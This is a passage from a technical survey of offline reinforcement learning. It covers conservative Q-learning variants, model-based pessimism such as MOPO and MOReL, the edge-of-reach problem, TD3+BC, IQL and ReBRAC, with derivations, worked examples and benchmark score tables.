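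The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives a fixed weight, often between 1 and 10, and the automatic adjustment as the two usual choices. *ACL-QL* (2024) compared CQL at $\alpha = 1$, 5, 10 and 20 over six seeds. Higher values usually did better on medium-expert data, and lower values did better on random data. The chi-squared formula accounts for this pattern, since staying close to the behaviour policy is sensible when that policy is good but harms performance when it is random.

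*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's scores on Walker2d changed sharply with $\alpha$, while its own variant, which uses multi-step returns, still did well when $\alpha$ was small. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) tests another variant and reports lower scores when $\alpha$ is above or below its tuned value. Q-values rose when $\alpha$ was too small and became far too low when it was too large.

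Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset at a million transitions and varied the mix of expert and random data. As the random share rose from 50% to 90%, CQL did steadily worse on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Suppose both policies visit the same state and never choose the same action there. A policy that copies the expert then has a chi-squared divergence from the data of $1/0.5-1=1$ in the even mixture and $1/0.1-1=9$ when a tenth of the data is expert, so the penalty is nine times as large even though 100,000 expert transitions remain. Real experts soon reach states that random policies do not, which reduces the effect.

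The proposed remedy strengthens the upward push so that a chi-squared divergence up to a threshold $\Delta$ incurs no penalty. In the two-action example, $\Delta=1$ would reduce the average deduction from 0.89 to 0.39. However, the user must also choose $\Delta$, and where the penalty is zero, nothing offsets sampling error.

### Mildly Conservative Q-learning

*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a more direct correction. It gives each unseen action a value just below that of the best recorded action in the same state, instead of pushing the value down without limit. In the right-hand room of the two-room problem, going right would get slightly less than 4.74. This is not a lower bound, since the true value under the best policy is 4.26, but the policy still chooses correctly because the best recorded action ranks higher.

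In practice, Mildly Conservative Q-learning (MCQ) cannot tell exactly which actions the data support. It trains a generative model to imitate the behaviour policy, samples ten actions from the model in each state, and uses the highest of their values as a target $y'$ for the learned policy's actions:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\big].$$

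On 15 datasets for the three robots, with four seeds, MCQ averaged 79.2 and CQL 67.3. The gain was largest on the three medium datasets (77.9 against 57.8), followed by the random ones (25.8 against 10.2), and smallest on the expert ones (104.9 against 100.4). This fits the view that CQL's penalty keeps a policy too close to data that leave room for improvement. However, Lyu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each dataset and ran CQL from its official code. MCQ is also sensitive to $\lambda$. Settings from 0.7 to just under 1 generally worked, but the estimated values collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3.

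Lyu and colleagues prove that the exact version of MCQ is at least as good as the behaviour policy, but the proof leaves out sampling error. MCQ in this form doesn't penalize any action that occurs in the data even once, so in the log with 10,000 rewards for arm A and four lucky ones for arm B, it would pick B, as the greedy rule does. A second theorem limits the overestimation that an imperfect generative model can cause to $\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\big)V_{\max}$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's error in total variation and $N$ is the number of sampled actions. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $N=10$, the limit is about 18% of the largest possible return.

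### Calibrated Q-learning

CQL's theorems limit how high its values can be but not how low. This causes trouble when a policy trained offline continues learning online. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports that CQL's performance often dropped at the start of online training and took many interactions to recover. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the recovery coincided with the critic's values jumping up to the range of the true returns.

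Suppose a learned policy is worth 60, but CQL estimates its value at −100. During online fine-tuning, the agent tries a poor action and finds that it is worth 10. Because 10 is far higher than −100, the actor shifts toward that action and away from the better policy it had already learned.

Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated with respect to a reference policy if the value it gives the learned policy is at least the reference policy's true value in every recorded state. Their method, Cal-QL, uses the behaviour policy as the reference and changes one term of the CQL loss. Instead of pushing down $Q(s,a)$, it pushes down

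$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^{\pi_b}(s)\big),$$

so the downward push stops once the value falls below that of the behaviour policy. The code reads $V^{\pi_b}(s)$ off the recorded returns, without bootstrapping. If the behaviour policy in the example is worth 50, the learned policy's value should stay near or above 50, and an action worth 10 is no temptation.

They explain the benefit by splitting the regret of each online round into

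$$\Big(V^*(s_0)-\max_a Q(s_0,a)\Big) + \Big(\max_a Q(s_0,a)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\Big).$$

Pessimism keeps the second bracketed term small but can make the first very large. Calibration limits the first term, and works best when the behaviour policy is nearly optimal.

The experiments covered 11 tasks with mazes, robot arms and simulated hands:

| Method | Average score before online learning | Average score after |
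|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| CQL offline, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

CQL and Cal-QL have nearly the same offline scores, so values that are far too low need not harm the offline policy. They matter once the critic compares old estimates with new experience. Dropping the penalty at the start of the online phase made performance worse, so too much pessimism was not the whole problem. The largest contrast was on the pen task, where CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during the online phase and Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

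How much calibration helps depends on the data. In a medium-sized AntMaze with varied data, the lower bound set by the behaviour policy's value almost never took effect, and CQL and Cal-QL performed alike. When the data came from a scripted controller that always walked between the same two points, CQL's values were far too low. Its performance dropped at the start of online learning and did not recover, while Cal-QL avoided the drop.

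## Penalties on a learned model of the environment

CQL and most of the other algorithms so far learn values directly from recorded transitions, so they have nothing to learn from when an action is missing from the data. Model-based offline RL instead trains a network to predict the next state and reward, then trains a policy with this network as a simulator, where the policy can try any action. But the simulator may be wrong away from the data, and a policy that maximizes simulated return tends to exploit errors that raise it. In May 2020, a month before CQL appeared, two groups proposed addressing this problem with pessimism about the model.

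### MOPO: subtracting the model's error from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the simulated reward wherever the model may be wrong. The size of the penalty comes from an exact formula for the error in a simulated return. Let $P$ be the true transition distribution and $\hat P$ the learned one. Write $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ for the return of $\pi$ in the learned model, $d^\pi_{\hat M}$ for its occupancy there, and $V^\pi$ for its value in the real environment. If the rewards are known, then

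$$J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]\Big].$$

To prove this, let $W_j$ be the return when the first $j$ transitions come from the model and all later ones from the environment. Then $W_0$ is the real return, and $W_j$ approaches the simulated return as $j$ grows. $W_{j+1}$ and $W_j$ differ in a single transition, which contributes $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the bracket, averaged over the states and actions that $\pi$ reaches at step $j$ in the model. Summing these differences gives the formula.

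Suppose a model of the two rooms wrongly predicts that going right in the right-hand room leads back to the left room. The policy that always goes right has a simulated return of 5.26 from the left room, although its true return is 1. In the simulation, it makes the mispredicted move 4.74 times, with later moves discounted. Each time, the model puts it in a room worth 1 instead of one worth 0. The formula gives $0.9 \times 4.74 \times 1 \approx 4.26$, which equals the gap between the simulated and true returns.

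The learner doesn't know $V^\pi$, but it does know that $V^\pi$ lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The bracket is therefore at most $V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between $\hat P$ and $P$, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If $u(s,a)$ is at least this distance everywhere, the penalized reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma V_{\max},$$

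makes the simulated return a lower bound on the real one. The three-line argument then applies to the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return:

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\text{cp}}}_{\hat M}}[u(s,a)].$$

As in pessimistic value iteration, only penalties on the comparator's path count, although here the path is the simulated one.

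The bound is very loose. In the two rooms, the wrong prediction is at a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, so the penalty is 9 per visit and the lower bound for always going right is about −37. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee is informative only if $u$ averages less than about 0.5% on the comparator's path. It is uninformative for the D4RL robots, because their movements are essentially deterministic and any Gaussian prediction is at a total variation distance of 1 from a deterministic outcome. Yu and colleagues also derive a version of the bound based on how far the predicted state lies from the true one. This version requires a limit on how steeply the value function can change, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

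MOPO's code uses a heuristic instead. It trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution, and it sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. This original penalty measures the noise that each network predicts, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement within an ensemble. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic has no theoretical guarantee. SAC then trains the policy on recorded transitions and on simulated rollouts of at most five steps that start from recorded states.

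On 12 D4RL robot datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the unpenalized online method it builds on. The penalty did not always help; on hopper-medium-expert, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. MOPO's advantage was clearest on tasks that required new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took data from a running HalfCheetah and changed the rewards to favour jumping. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 1,070 for the best model-free method and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to its recorded direction, MOPO succeeded at 30 degrees and failed at 60 and 90.

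Their ablations give a first hint that accurate error estimates may not matter most. Removing the penalty ruined the jumping policy on average, though results varied widely between seeds, and made no difference on halfcheetah-medium-replay. Replacing the heuristic with the model's true prediction error, which only a simulator can supply, raised the return on that dataset from 6,406 to 6,984 but gave slightly worse results on the jumping task.

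### MOReL: stopping at unfamiliar actions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model is within total variation distance $\alpha$ of the truth there. In the pessimistic model, every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives a low reward at every step. In the two rooms, with shuttling data and a HALT reward of 0, this model assigns the true values to both shuttling and always going right, as the version-space rule does.

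The cost of stopping depends on how soon a good policy would need an unknown action. Let $T$ be the first time that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes one in the real environment. For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and leaving out errors in planning and in the distribution of starting states, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\big].$$

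More data shrink the first term, but the second remains if the optimal policy leaves the region the data cover. With $\gamma=0.99$, an unknown action at step 50 can lower the return by about 60% of the full range of returns, and one at step 500 by less than 1%. In the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than a logarithmic factor, at least when the optimal policy rarely leaves the covered region.

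In practice, the code trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their mean predictions differ by more than a threshold. With this hard threshold, a policy cannot benefit from briefly leaving the known region. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return.

Kidambi and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, the policy's return in their pessimistic model closely followed its real return and never exceeded it by much. Without the HALT state, policies often improved at first and then deteriorated after a few hundred updates. Researchers still use this construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated episodes in unreliable regions and gives a reward of 0 from then on, whereas MOReL often uses a large negative reward.

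### The worst model that fits the data

MOPO and MOReL both need an error estimate at every state and action. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, avoid this by taking the worst case over whole models, much as the version-space rule does with Q-functions. They start with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of transition models, find the one that makes the recorded transitions most likely, and keep every model in the class whose predictions on the data are close to it. If $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the set of survivors, the learned policy is

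$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P'\in\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}} J_{P'}(\pi).$$

If the class contains the true model, it survives with high probability, so the minimum is a valid lower bound. By the three-line argument, the loss is at most the amount by which the worst surviving model underrates the comparator. The simulation formula, with the real and learned environments exchanged, bounds this amount by the model's error on the comparator's real path. Coverage then relates that error to the error on the data, which gives, up to a constant factor,

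$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\mathcal{M}}_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\mathcal{M}}_\pi = \max_{P'\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(P',P)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(P',P)^2\big]}.$$

The coefficient $C^{\mathcal{M}}_\pi$ is never larger than the ordinary coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ and can be much smaller. Suppose the next room depends only on the action in every model in the class. The shuttling data then also determine what happens when the agent goes right in the right-hand room. For the policy that always goes right, the ordinary coefficient is infinite, while the model-based one is at most 2.

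The theorem needs realizability but not Bellman completeness, because a transition model can be fit by ordinary supervised learning on the next states recorded in the dataset, whereas a candidate Q-function produces its own regression labels. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the policy class, so the comparator can be any covered policy, even one whose actions depend on the whole history. However, realizability is a stronger assumption for a model than for a Q-function, since the model must predict the entire next state, including details that don't affect the reward. Finding the worst model for every policy is also impractical in general. Uehara and Sun therefore propose a Bayesian alternative that samples a model from the posterior before each policy update. It needs no explicit penalty, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

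*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) turns the worst-case idea into a deep algorithm. RAMBO alternates between training the policy in a learned model and changing the model to lower that policy's value, while a likelihood term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions. It therefore makes the transitions pessimistic instead of penalizing the reward. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to RAMBO, because it takes gradient steps on one model instead of searching the whole set of plausible models. ARMOR is similar, but its policy maximizes, and its model minimizes, the policy's advantage over a reference policy.

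### How well the penalties track model error

The penalties in MOPO and MOReL are meant to measure how wrong the model is. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this against the real simulator. In the first experiment, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured errors on data from other policies. In the second, they trained policies without a penalty, chose the five whose returns in the learned model most exceeded their real returns, and replayed the model-generated states and actions in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets and 12 seeds.

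| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

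The first three penalties rank errors fairly well, despite their different formulas. The third combines predicted noise with disagreement and does slightly better than the other two. But on HalfCheetah, all of them are less reliable when a policy exploits the model, which is when an error estimate matters most. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a penalty is as large as the theorems require.

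Lu and colleagues found that the better penalties detect large prediction errors more reliably than they detect distance from the data. For identifying the worst 10% of cases, the ensemble's standard deviation had an area under the curve of 0.90 for prediction error and 0.79 for distance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may be an advantage, because a low penalty allows the policy to go far from the data where the model predicts well, whereas a method that penalizes every departure would not. Errors along a simulated rollout also came in spikes, from which the simulation could recover, and did not always accumulate.

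Tuning mattered more than the choice among the better penalties. Yu and colleagues had tried only 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight and the rollout length. Lu and colleagues searched over the penalty, its weight, the number of models and rollouts of up to 50 steps, which raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. On hopper-medium-expert, the score using MOPO's penalty rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with a weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, so no single weight turned these estimates into suitable penalties.

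This puts the tuned version level with MOReL's published average of 64.4, although that average came from a newer version of the datasets with better data. The search also relied on the simulator. A more realistic test used the ensemble's standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and the same rule for adjusting the weight on every dataset. It still averaged 49.0, well above MOPO with settings chosen for each dataset.

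### What happens with a perfect model

If model error is the problem, a perfect model should solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. With no model error, the usual penalties are all zero, so the methods that use them reduce to the same algorithm. The table compares this algorithm with MOBILE, a strong recent method that penalizes model uncertainty, and RAVL, the paper's proposed remedy.

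| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
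| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Making the model perfect ruined the policy on five of these eight datasets. The cause is the short rollouts, which practitioners use to keep model errors from accumulating. With rollouts of $k$ steps, some states may be reachable from the data in exactly $k$ steps but no sooner, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They appear in the simulated data only as next states. Their values enter the labels for other states, but no transition starts from them, so training never corrects their own values.

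Suppose a dataset contains only one state, A. Staying in A gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while leaving gives no reward and leads to a dead end, B, where every reward is 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying forever has a value of 5. One-step rollouts include transitions from A to A and from A to B, but none from B. If the network happens to give B a value of 8, leaving appears to have a value of 7.2, so the policy chooses the dead end. Every simulated transition is correct, and more one-step rollouts would not fix the error. Two-step rollouts would include transitions from B, which would bring its estimated value down to 0.

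This is the same failure as in the two-room table, but with unvisited states instead of unrecorded actions. A fixed error at the edge would raise the values of earlier states by at most the error's discounted size. In a neural network, though, raising the values of nearby states can also raise the value at the edge, so the error can keep growing.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In a simple two-dimensional environment with perfect dynamics, the standard procedure produced values that kept growing and a policy that headed for an arbitrary edge state. Inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states fixed the problem completely, though it changed values at only 0.4% of states during training. On D4RL, Sims and colleagues compared simulated rewards with real ones. On Walker2d medium-expert data, both averaged 3.96 per step, while the Q-values grew beyond $10^{10}$. For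 exaggerated rewards to explain such Q-values, they would have had to be about $10^8$ per step.

RAVL drops the penalty on the model and takes the minimum over an ensemble of Q-networks, as SAC-N and EDAC do. The minimum mainly lowers the values of states that training never updates. RAVL treats familiar and unfamiliar actions alike as long as the rollouts continue beyond them, so it can depart from the behaviour policy more freely than EDAC. With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over 12 datasets, against 76.0 for EDAC, 80.0 for MOBILE, 70.3 for MOPO and 67.7 for RAMBO. RAMBO's adversarial model therefore brought no general advantage, and on walker2d-medium-expert RAMBO scored 56.7 against 112.9 for MOPO.

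### Which error the penalties correct

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Models are less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so a penalty on model uncertainty discourages the policy from visiting those states even if the model is accurate there. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's Q-networks on three datasets. These correlations are modest, and Lu and colleagues found linear correlations of 0.41 to 0.55 between the same penalty and true model error. We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether the penalty mainly corrects for model error or for the edge-of-reach problem.

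The experiment with true dynamics is stronger evidence, because it removes model error entirely and the failure remains. It does not show that model errors are harmless, since D4RL models are very accurate over short rollouts. Sims and colleagues expect both problems to matter where dynamics are harder to learn. The result may also not extend to the original MOReL, which trains its policy with a different algorithm. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOReL's creators say it does not need severely shortened rollouts.

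The experiment does not contradict MOPO's theorem. With a perfect model and $u=0$, the theorem guarantees the optimal policy, but it assumes that the learner finds the best policy in the model, which SAC with short rollouts fails to do. This failure may also help explain why long rollouts succeeded in Lu and colleagues' search, since longer rollouts can update states that shorter ones reach only at the end. Their search changed the penalty and other settings at the same time, so it cannot isolate this effect.

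Later work treats the problem as one of rollout length. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) argues that short rollouts rely on many biased value estimates, while long ones accumulate model errors. To address this, it uses models that predict the result of several actions at once. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) agrees that the edge-of-reach problem is distinct from accumulated model error, but objects that RAVL still depends on short rollouts. Its own method uses long rollouts without a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives the older explanation, justifying the penalties by the danger of model errors outside the data.

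The right penalty also depends on what happens after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that balance simulated return and model uncertainty differently. The most cautious policy did best when online training continued on the same task, but the policy with the highest simulated return adapted best when the dynamics and rewards changed. Its method therefore keeps a pool of policies and chooses among them during online training, instead of fixing one penalty weight in advance.

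## Staying close to the behaviour policy, and fair comparisons of the methods

The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and the ensemble methods depend on an estimate of where the model or the critic is wrong. Two of the most widely used offline algorithms, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), compute neither such an estimate nor a confidence bound. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to the actor's loss, and IQL estimates high values using only the actions in the data. Both still performed well when researchers retested many methods under equal conditions.

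### TD3+BC

TD3 is an online actor-critic algorithm that extends DDPG and uses the lower of two critics in its labels. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept its critic and added a behaviour-cloning (BC) term, which is plain imitation, to the actor's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}.$$

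Here $\pi(s)$ is a single action. They set $\alpha = 2.5$ on every dataset, and their only other change was to rescale the state features.

If $Q$ has a constant slope near the data, the best action is $\bar a(s) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_a Q$, where $\bar a(s)$ is the average recorded action. Suppose $Q$ averages 100 and rises by 20 per unit of action. Then $\lambda = 0.025$, and the policy moves 0.25 away from the average recorded action. Multiplying all rewards by ten would not change this distance, unlike in CQL with a fixed $\alpha$. But the distance doesn't depend on the amount of data. The squared term pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, so if half the recorded drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the policy is pulled towards driving straight ahead.

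On 15 robot datasets, TD3+BC averaged 65.3, compared with 51.0 for CQL (rerun from its official code) and 39.7 for imitation. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took over four hours. TD3+BC's results were nearly the same with $\alpha$ at 2 or 3 and got worse on some tasks at 1 or 4. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's implementation changes, such as its larger networks and pre-trained actor, its scores fell sharply on many datasets. Some of CQL's strength therefore came from details unrelated to its penalty.

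Fujimoto and Gu (2021) found that in every offline method they tested, including their own TD3+BC, returns varied widely between episodes and between late checkpoints of the same run. This rarely happened with online training. A policy with a good average score can therefore still do very badly in some episodes.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed unseen actions from value training altogether. IQL trains a state-value function $V$ alongside $Q$:

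$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \min_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first loss is expectile regression, a lopsided form of least squares. At $\tau = 0.5$ it gives the ordinary average, so IQL learns the value of the behaviour policy. At $\tau = 0.9$ an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, which pushes $V$ towards the best recorded actions. Suppose that a tenth of the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0:

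| $\tau$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest value attainable with actions the behaviour policy might take. The separate $V$ matters when outcomes are random, because an expectile of $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ would also give extra weight to lucky transitions, whereas the second loss averages over lucky and unlucky ones.

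A last step, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), extracts the policy by weighted imitation:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

This step lets IQL solve the two-room problem with shuttling data even when $Q$ has only one value per action, provided that $V$ and the policy can differ between the rooms. Whole-function pessimism failed with this class of $Q$ functions. IQL's values, 5.26 and 4.74, are correct. A greedy policy would still go right in the right-hand room, but weighted imitation can copy only "left" there.

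On nine robot datasets, IQL averaged 76.9, CQL 77.6 and TD3+BC 75.3. On the six AntMaze tasks, which require stitching, IQL averaged 63.0, CQL 50.6 and TD3+BC 27.3. Kostrikov and colleagues ran IQL with $\tau=0.9$ and $\beta=10$ on the mazes and $\tau=0.7$ and $\beta=3$ on the robot datasets.

### A worst case over unknown rewards

Neither algorithm is pessimistic in the strict sense of choosing the policy with the highest lower estimate of value. An appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues that methods like IQL are nevertheless solving a worst-case problem. It considers the update

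$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a'),$$

in which the maximum covers recorded actions only. Now take every decision process that matches the data at the recorded state-action pairs. At all other pairs, the reward may be anything in the allowed range, and the agent then enters an absorbing state where rewards are just as unknown. In the worst case, an unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward forever. No recorded action can be worth less, so a worst-case planner can ignore unrecorded actions, which gives exactly the update above. The construction resembles MOReL's HALT state, with every unrecorded pair treated as unknown.

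The appendix applies this result to IQL and several earlier methods, but not to TD3+BC, whose critic evaluates actions that are not in the data. TD3+BC adds a finite penalty when the actor departs from the data, and a steep enough error in the critic can outweigh that penalty.

The proposition matches even IQL only loosely. In a continuous problem, almost every recorded state occurs only once, with one action, so the maximum over recorded actions would just be the behaviour policy's value. IQL does better because its networks generalize between similar states, which the proposition doesn't cover. The worst case also treats recorded outcomes as exact, which ignores sampling error.

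In the log with 10,000 rewards averaging 0.60 for arm A and four averaging 0.95 for arm B, IQL estimates B's value as 0.95. Its imitation step then gives each arm a probability proportional to $n_a e^{\beta \hat R(a)}$, so at $\beta=10$ it plays B only about 1.3% of the time. If the log were a thousand times larger, with 4,000 rewards for B and the same averages, IQL would still play B about 1.3% of the time, while the lower confidence bound rule would switch to B. The imitation step limits an action according to how common it is relative to the others, not how well the data determine its value.

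### Small departures over many steps

Limiting how far the policy departs from the data at each step does not control which states it reaches. Suppose the learned policy is at most $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any action. Importance weights multiply along a trajectory, so, as Jiang and Xie note, their product over $H$ steps stays bounded only if $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ is about $1+1/H$, which allows only policies very close to the behaviour policy.

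Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action 80% of the time and the learned policy always takes it. The ratio at each step is only 1.25. But if reaching some state takes 50 such actions in a row, the learned policy always reaches it, while only about one logged episode in 70,000 does. The worst-case argument would still hold with unlimited data, because every state on the path would appear in the log, but with a million transitions the estimated value of that path may depend on a single episode or on none.

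When different paths lead back to the same states, though, the coverage coefficient can stay small, as it did in the problem with one state and two actions. A per-step limit is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for coverage. TD3+BC and IQL apply their imitation terms only in recorded states. If the policy reaches other states, its actions there depend on how its network generalizes.

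### ReBRAC

In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues asked how much of the progress since TD3+BC came from implementation details. Their algorithm, ReBRAC, adds several of these details to TD3+BC: deeper networks, larger batches for the robot tasks, a higher discount factor for the maze tasks, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals between a critic's layers. It also subtracts a separately weighted imitation penalty when computing the critic's labels.

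They tuned the two penalty weights on four random seeds and tested the best values on ten new seeds. They retuned TD3+BC and IQL in the same way but copied CQL's scores from earlier papers.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL (copied) | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 robot datasets | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| 6 AntMaze datasets | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| 12 simulated-hand datasets | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

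In the ablations, ReBRAC averaged 72.2 over all these tasks on four seeds. Removing the actor's penalty lowered this to 11.4, and removing layer normalization lowered it to 38.0. Removing the critic's penalty, the only part of ReBRAC designed to make the value estimates more cautious, lowered it only to 71.5. Tarasov and colleagues cite parallel work in which layer normalization prevented extreme value extrapolation, so this ordinary network component may have part of the effect that value penalties were meant to have.

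### Equal tuning budgets

ReBRAC's comparison still let each method use the simulator freely during tuning. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same limited number of test episodes. They compared ten algorithms on nine datasets covering robots, a simulated hand, a kitchen and mazes. For each algorithm on each dataset, they trained 20 policies, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers.

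They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and tests them one episode at a time, choosing which to test next by an upper confidence bound rule. After each episode they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far. They repeated the simulation 500 times.

No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC ranked first on five of the nine datasets for at least one choice of the number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. On datasets that didn't come from the three standard robots, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO (which combines a learned model with CQL's penalty) never ranked above sixth or beat imitation. Their original papers had tested them only on simulated robots.

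Testing more policies sometimes led to choosing a worse one. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. When each policy gets only one trial, a lucky episode can make one of these look best.

The model-based methods performed poorly, but their models may still have been useful. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's model with ReBRAC's policy training, and the combination beat the other model-based methods on six datasets.

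### Where the theory-inspired methods rank

Jackson and colleagues also published scores from a check of their code, with five seeds per dataset. Averaging them separately for the "expert" datasets, which contain only an expert's transitions, changes the ranking:

| Method | 12 robot datasets without pure expert data | 3 expert datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 71.0 | 65.3 |
| EDAC | 69.9 | 28.7 |
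| ReBRAC | 69.5 | 109.0 |
| IQL | 61.2 | 104.8 |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 105.9 |
| MOPO | 54.2 | 40.1 |
| CQL | 52.1 | 2.4 |
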